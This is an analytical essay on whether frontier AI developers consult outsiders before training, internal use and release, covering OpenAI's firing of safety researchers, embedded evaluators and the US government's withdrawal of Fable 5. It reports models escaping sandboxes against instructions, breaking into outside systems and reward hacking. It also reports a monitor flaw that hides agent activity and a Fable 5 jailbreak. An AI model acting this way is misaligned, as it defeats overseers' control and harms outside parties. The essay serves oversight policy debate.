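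The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter states that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

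Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and then couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they generally keep employment matters private. They also said they agreed with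 the letter's requests on outside assessors and on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, especially when it invites in assessors who also work with its rivals. It may also have good legal reasons for not publishing the details. But its explanation is general enough to cover anything from a serious leak to a technicality. The two accounts could also both be true, since a manager can punish a troublesome critic for a breach he would have overlooked in someone else.

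The effect on evaluators is the same whoever is right. Wijk and colleagues wrote that talking with many "forthcoming" researchers at OpenAI had helped them. An employee who has watched a colleague lose his job after serving as METR's contact will probably be less forthcoming. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

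The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI asked the company, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This would protect the company's secrets as well as its employees. For example, a developer could publish at the start of each review the few subjects that employees may not discuss with the evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who avoids them. It could still dismiss someone for a real leak, and would have a written rule to show that the leak was the reason.

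## Whether consultation before release comes too late

Outsiders usually test a frontier model shortly before its release. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, often with fewer limits than customers face, and a promise of pre-release testing doesn't cover that earlier use.

Developers don't claim that this period is safe. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The disagreement is about whether a company can usefully consult outsiders on work that its staff change every day.

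### How a model can do harm before its release

During training, OpenAI keeps a model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. Staff who later use the model for practical work can give it much more access, including to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post.

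OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, had already copied the method. The method was good and the result was harmless, but an unreleased model had affected people outside the company against OpenAI's instructions.

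Faults in an unreleased model can also carry over to later models, because developers use models to write training code, produce training data and grade other models. Testers may find such a fault in a later model before its release without being able to tell where it came from.

Attackers can also steal a model before its release. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by early April it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

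Outsiders have to form their views from what the company has published. The same post, from 31 August, describes a training problem that Anthropic had dealt with in February. If models speed up AI research, six months could become a long time to be behind, especially for legislators deciding whether the companies need stricter rules.

### What testing through an interface misses

Outside evaluators mostly reach a model through an API, an interface for sending it prompts and receiving its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong way to assess the risks of internal use. Evaluators can learn what a model is able and inclined to do, but not what work staff give it, what it has permission to access or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers,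 but the testers would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and the original would keep changing.

The best evidence for this argument is a pilot from March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, making Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed all the activity of subagents, which agents start to do part of their work. Even a year of testing the model through an API might not have revealed either problem.

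A developer's own statistics can mislead outsiders too. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues point out that coverage can be nearly complete for one kind of activity and absent for another.

Their proposal is for embedded evaluators to start with three areas:

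- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and recognise harmful behaviour, and whether alerts reach a reviewer in time. METR has found that letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raises the average share of bad behaviour they catch from 52% to 80%.
- **Security controls and permissions.** Evaluators would tell capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes the company really uses. They would also check whether agents can get data, credentials or computing power that their tasks don't require. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents work in sandboxes.
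- **Alignment.** Evaluators would look for deception and for reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task properly. They would do this throughout the model's life, and would also judge whether current methods are likely to work on more capable models.

Testing only the finished model may be riskiest for alignment. After Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

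Charnock and colleagues want this work to be continuous, because a developer's systems can change soon after a visit. Under their proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's trust. Later, the most serious ones would go to a government body as a last resort. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

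Like the conditions in September's open letter, these main recommendations don't require a developer to wait for the evaluators. A company could follow them all and still start a large training run the day before a critical report came out.

The researchers acknowledge several drawbacks. Evaluators inside the building may overhear secrets unrelated to their work. A court could also demand their notes, just as a judge ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While the practice is voluntary, only companies that let evaluators in face these risks. Time that evaluators spend inside one company may also leave them less time for tests elsewhere.

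Exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, which the researchers suggest as a possible remedy, would do more harm than good. A company would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were bad, which would defeat the researchers' own rule against suppressing a finding because it is unfavourable.

### Who was consulted before the decisions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several internal decisions from 2026 in some detail. The table lists any outsiders they said they consulted beforehand.

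| Decision | When | Outsiders consulted, by the company's account | Date of that account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking | February | None named | 31 August |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | April | None named | 31 August |
| OpenAI paused and then restored limited internal use of its long-running model | Before 20 July | None named | 20 July |
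| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold | July and August | None named | 18 August |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, then resumed most training | After the July disclosures | None named; a METR review of the incidents was to follow | 31 August |
| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | 20 September to 1 October | None named | 23 October, for the restart |

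Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. The Greek report doesn't mention outside advice.

The companies may have consulted people in confidence, which the public record wouldn't show. But both stopped valuable work on their own initiative. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which are sensible reasons that it didn't need an outsider to point out.

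Requiring consultation before a pause would be a mistake, since a developer that sees danger should be able to stop at once. The case for requiring it is stronger before a restart. By then the company has usually had days or weeks to prepare, staff want to get back to work, and the people who made the repairs may also decide whether the repairs are good enough.

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, but failed. An outsider might well have agreed with OpenAI's rating, but OpenAI was judging its own safeguards at a time when it wanted to start using the model again.

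In September, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents attack them. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The test was serious, but an outside reviewer would still have wanted to ask about routes that were harder to exploit. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions OpenAI consulting anyone outside the company about the restart.

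OpenAI came closest to consulting outsiders in the summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The tests, which were separate from the two organisations' investigation of the Hugging Face attack, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI was reviewing its paused research one workload at a time to decide what could safely resume, so the findings were timely. OpenAI said they helped it strengthen its safeguards.

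But there is no public sign that OpenAI asked the two researchers whether any of that work should resume, and they had not verified the company's repairs when they published in October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### The case against a duty at this stage

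Unlike a release, which happens on a particular day, training is a long series of small choices. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the sets of tasks from which a model learns, faster than its own systems could check them, so outsiders couldn't have given an opinion on each one. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

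Internal use is even harder to divide into decisions. Suppose a developer's staff change what their agents may do 20 times each working day, or about 5,000 times a year. If an outsider spent one hour on each change, the work would require nearly three full-time reviewers. Each review might also be out of date within days. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during their visit.

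Outside access during training also exposes more secrets. An evaluator who watches a model being trained may learn how to build it, while one who tests it just before release sees a product that rivals will soon be able to buy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. They also note that a developer's own employees may be able to move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under strict terms could be the smaller risk. Protecting intellectual property is therefore a good reason to vet evaluators and limit what they take away, but not to keep them out.

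Another objection is that if developers had to prove a model safe to outsiders before anyone inside could use it, they might find some faults later, or only after release. OpenAI says it found faults in its long-running model by letting a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, after its existing tests had missed them. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

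This is a strong argument against demanding that proof in advance, but a much weaker one against letting an outsider check the trial's conditions, such as who has access, what the monitors cover and how quickly someone can stop the model. OpenAI's trial depended on those conditions, and the model still got out of its sandbox.

### Reviewing the rules instead of each decision

Outsiders could instead review a developer's standing rules and its safety cases, in which it argues that a system is safe enough. Staff could then make everyday decisions within rules that an outsider had already examined. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about developing models as well as deploying them.

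OpenAI took up the idea during its September pause, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Scholars are still debating what a safety case for AI should look like, a debate that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as "nascent".

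IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the senior managers who would review each case, any one of whom could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company would also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing data or grading other models, and undo the model's influence.

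This is much better than an informal decision to carry on, because a single worried manager could stop a run. But all the listed reviewers work for the company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's November post extended safety reviews to both. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

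An outside review of rules and safety cases might well have caught the gap behind the 2026 Hugging Face attack. Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. An outsider who read the monitoring rules in June could have asked why tests of hacking skill were exempt.

The same review would probably have missed the September escape, because the rule was sound but a configuration error gave a model limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. An outsider would have had to recheck a sample of the dismissed warnings to discover this. So outside reviewers need to test live systems and inspect records as well as read documents, which requires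 roughly the access that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

A commitment like this could let a developer tighten its rules immediately but require it to consult an outsider before loosening them. The developer could also have to consult before first giving a more capable model access to internal systems, and before restarting work it stopped after a serious incident. Perhaps a dozen of the 5,000 yearly changes in the invented example would require consultation. The developer might describe a loosening as routine maintenance, so the evaluator should be able to see the log of changes and object. The managers with a veto should receive the evaluator's opinion before they sign.

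OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a trigger that could also apply during training. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. Developers can measure perplexity during training, long before they decide whether to release the model.

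OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because those values come from its internal code. An embedded evaluator could check them by running that code on the company's premises. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Unless they also specify who judges the proof, a developer could submit it to its own managers and pass the limit without consulting anyone else.

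## What happened when the US government became the outside party

A government can tell a developer things that private evaluators usually can't, such as which software flaws foreign spies are exploiting. Unlike METR or Apollo, it can also force the developer to act. In June 2026 the US government used that power against Anthropic, whose models it had been testing by agreement for nearly two years. Within two weeks it also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Both episodes bear on whether a developer should commit to consulting a government.

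### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. They provided for testing and advice but gave the institute no power to delay a release.

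The companies already had some experience of this. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that working with the US institute made the company better at identifying and reducing risks.

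In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments, which few private evaluators could offer.

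CAISI and its partners had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI policy. If a developer had promised in 2024 to follow the institute's advice, by 2026 it would have been committed to following the advice of a body with a new name and new instructions.

### What the June order provides

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made the administration more interested in testing models before release. In April, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials then argued for weeks about how to respond. An early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory. A later draft would have given the government 90 days of access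 to a model, but President Trump abandoned it in May.

He signed a milder version on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has four main provisions:

- Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
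- Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.
- Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days can come much earlier than just before public release, which is when press accounts often placed them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April, and the public got a model of that class only in June. If another developer released a covered model in the same two stages, the government's 30 days would come before the partners received it, and the partners would receive it about two months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a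 developer could offer three days and still be within the framework. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order does not let the government approve or block a launch.

The section covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone. It also ties the government's access to a model's release. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model that is still under development, but the order includes no request that they consult anyone before using a model internally.

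An official rather than the developer decides whether a model is covered, which removes one weakness of the companies' own policies. But the test is secret, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies and that the public won't be able to comment on the criteria the way it can on most federal standards. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use this kind of influence against companies in conflict with the administration.

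The bar on mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It limits how officials may read section 3, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Commerce Department used one of those other powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

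According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours in total looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

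On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Over the next three days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider but also competes with it for business customers, so its interests were mixed.

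At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He used the department's powers over exports to require the company to get permission before letting any foreign national anywhere use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the letter did not order the company to shut them down for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the US use of export controls on AI.

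A rule based on nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the method as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have used export law, which covers foreign access, because it was the fastest power they had. thezvi points out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the rule also shut out UK AISI, one of the bodies that had tested the safeguards before the launch.

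### Two accounts of the same week

On 13 June, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and New Kerala (2026) quote it at length. His account conflicts with Anthropic's on several points.

| | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
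| Warning | The administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused" | The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak |
| Seriousness | Anyone would have to call a jailbreak that lets people operate a "cyber weapon" serious | The jailbreak was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws without one |
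| Priorities | Anthropic cared more about keeping its consumer product online than about safety | Its safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and no developer could promise perfect ones |
| Remedy | Anthropic should patch the jailbreak, after which the government would want to lift the restriction | A narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people |

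Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the reported jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), also concluded that the supposed jailbreak was ordinary bug fixing.

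Anthropic's test showed that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but the same method might have worked on harder ones. thezvi, who sided with Anthropic, proposed an experiment to settle this. It would use real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found a flaw that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not exploit. Testers who didn't know where the flaw was would try the method on Fable, while others would use the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Neither side seems to have published such a test.

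Whether Amodei refused to fix the problem is harder to judge. According to IBTimes UK, he spoke to senior officials several times and argued that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. But the source who described the 90-minute deadline also said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before then. Both accounts could be true if officials raised a technical flaw, Amodei played it down, and nobody told him that the Commerce Department was about to act. A written warning with a deadline would have left much less room for dispute.

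The government may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label it a supply-chain risk after they failed to renegotiate a contract. Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes, and no public evidence shows that he was wrong.

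### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to NDTV Profit (2026), co-founder Tom Brown took over the negotiations from Amodei. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, although Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had to do to satisfy officials. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

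Anthropic's one technical change had been to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous, its customers got a slightly worse product for very little extra security. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

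The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give selected agencies earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing.
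- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing practice and new proposals. Bloomberg's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) quotes a vaguer letter from Lutnick. He wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

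The commitment on early access goes further than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which doesn't require it to consult any government about a model. But the published version doesn't specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier, how many days the agencies get or whether Anthropic will wait for their findings. Anthropic still makes the final decision, at least under the written terms. Lutnick, however, wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

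### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, then asked the company to release it only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

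On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder wording, stating that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Unlike sharing a list of customers, requiring approval for each one gives the government the final say over who can use the model.

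OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. It called its cooperation a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks, and wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases".

No law required OpenAI to agree to the government's request. But the government made it two weeks after forcing a competitor to withdraw a product, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI could reasonably have worried that refusing would lead to an order, so it is difficult to describe the limited release as either wholly voluntary or compulsory.

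The delay may have done some good, because OpenAI kept testing the model during the preview. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cyber capability but below Critical, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Neither the administration nor OpenAI has explained what risk limiting access to 20 companies was supposed to reduce, or what would have to happen before the limit ended.

OpenAI's customers were disrupted less than Anthropic's, because they waited for a new product instead of losing one they already used. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. This is a point in favour of early consultation, since a government's objection to a model does less damage if it comes before people depend on the model.

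Holding back information from officials would probably not have helped OpenAI or Anthropic for long, since Amazon could find a jailbreak in a public model and report it without the developer's permission. A sceptic could still argue that OpenAI gave officials a month to think of restrictions, but Anthropic also let the government test its safeguards early, and officials objected only after the launch.

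### The framework that nobody outside can read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the repeatable process that OpenAI wanted. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents.

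The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, the legal publication Lawfare described it as still unreleased. In Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He asked, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

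Developers who attended the August meeting may know the answers. If so, the framework could already make the government's behaviour more predictable for them. It helps the smaller AI labs that objected to the secrecy much less. If a company said publicly that it had followed the framework, nobody outside could check what that meant.

### What a fixed procedure would have changed

The Fable 5 case shows that keeping outside input voluntary gives companies little protection from government intervention in their decisions. Anthropic had worked with US testers since 2024 and had let the government test this model before launch. The government still forced it to withdraw the model three days after launch, and ten days after the order promised a voluntary framework.

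Developers therefore have a practical reason to want a binding procedure, even if they dislike regulation, because a law that specified what officials must do before restricting a model would constrain the government as well as the company. Anthropic asked for roughly this on the day of the shutdown, when it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also concluded that government approval of frontier models lacked a set process.

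An invented procedure shows what difference one could make. Suppose a law let the commerce secretary restrict a released model at once in an emergency, on these conditions:

1. The department must give the developer its evidence within 24 hours, including any report from another company.
2. CAISI must test within five days whether the jailbreak gives an attacker more help than models already available to the public.
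3. The restriction must be the narrowest one that deals with the danger.
4. The order lapses after ten days unless a court extends it.

Anthropic would have received Amazon's report by the evening of 13 June. CAISI would have had to report on the disputed question by 17 June. The department might have had to accept a narrower measure, since Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model and could have passed on more. Without a court's approval, the order would have lapsed on 22 June, eight days before the government lifted it.

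The same conditions would still have allowed a restriction if the government had been right. If CAISI had found that the jailbreak gave attackers something new, the department would have had strong evidence to take to court. The public would also have learned which side was right, which it still can't tell with confidence.

A procedure like this needs an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to do, and how easily other people could discover the method. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first two.

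These are sensible questions, but companies are writing the standard for when governments should leave them alone, and the government has not agreed to use it. CAISI could apply the same four criteria and set its own thresholds, which would give developers nearly as much certainty without letting them decide how much risk is acceptable.

A statute would also have to address officials' existing powers. If Congress created a careful procedure but left the export rules as they were, a commerce secretary could ignore the procedure and send another letter. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the directive raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all. Anthropic resolved its case by negotiation, so no court ruled on those questions.

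### Consulting a government without promising to obey it

The events of 2026 suggest that it would be a mistake for a developer to go further and promise to follow the government's advice about its models, even though the government represents the public and no private evaluator does.

The government did not have a single view, so a developer that promised to follow it would in practice be following whichever office was pressing hardest at the time. CAISI helped test models, the NSA's director decides which ones count as covered, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, Lutnick told Altman he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source quoted by Axios.

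The advice could also favour less caution. The June order's stated purpose includes making sure that the best and most secure technology "is deployed rapidly". If officials wanted an American model on the market before a Chinese one, they might urge a developer to release it before the developer's staff thought it was ready. A developer that had promised to follow government advice could not refuse without breaking that promise.

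Promises to one government can conflict with promises to another. UK AISI lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order, and Conner's question about foreign governments suggests that the new framework could have a similar effect. A developer that had committed to British testing before every release might be legally unable to honor that commitment. It would need to include an exception for legal orders and disclose when it used it.

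Political disputes make all of this worse. Anthropic was in court against one part of the government when another part shut down its best model. OpenAI had no comparable dispute but still received a request, which is some evidence that officials really were worried about cyber capabilities. But OpenAI's request came before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after launching, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference was due to timing and how much to politics.

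These objections apply to obeying a government, and most of the case for consulting one still holds. A developer could promise to give CAISI a fixed number of days with any model above a stated cyber threshold, and to answer its findings in writing before deciding what to do. The developer would still have to obey a lawful order, but it would have promised nothing further to officials whose instructions might change within ten days.

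It could add a duty to consult an evaluator outside government. CAISI can test against classified threats, and a private evaluator is more likely to be able to publish its findings. If one became politicized, the developer would still have to consult the other, and the public could compare what each disclosed about the same model.
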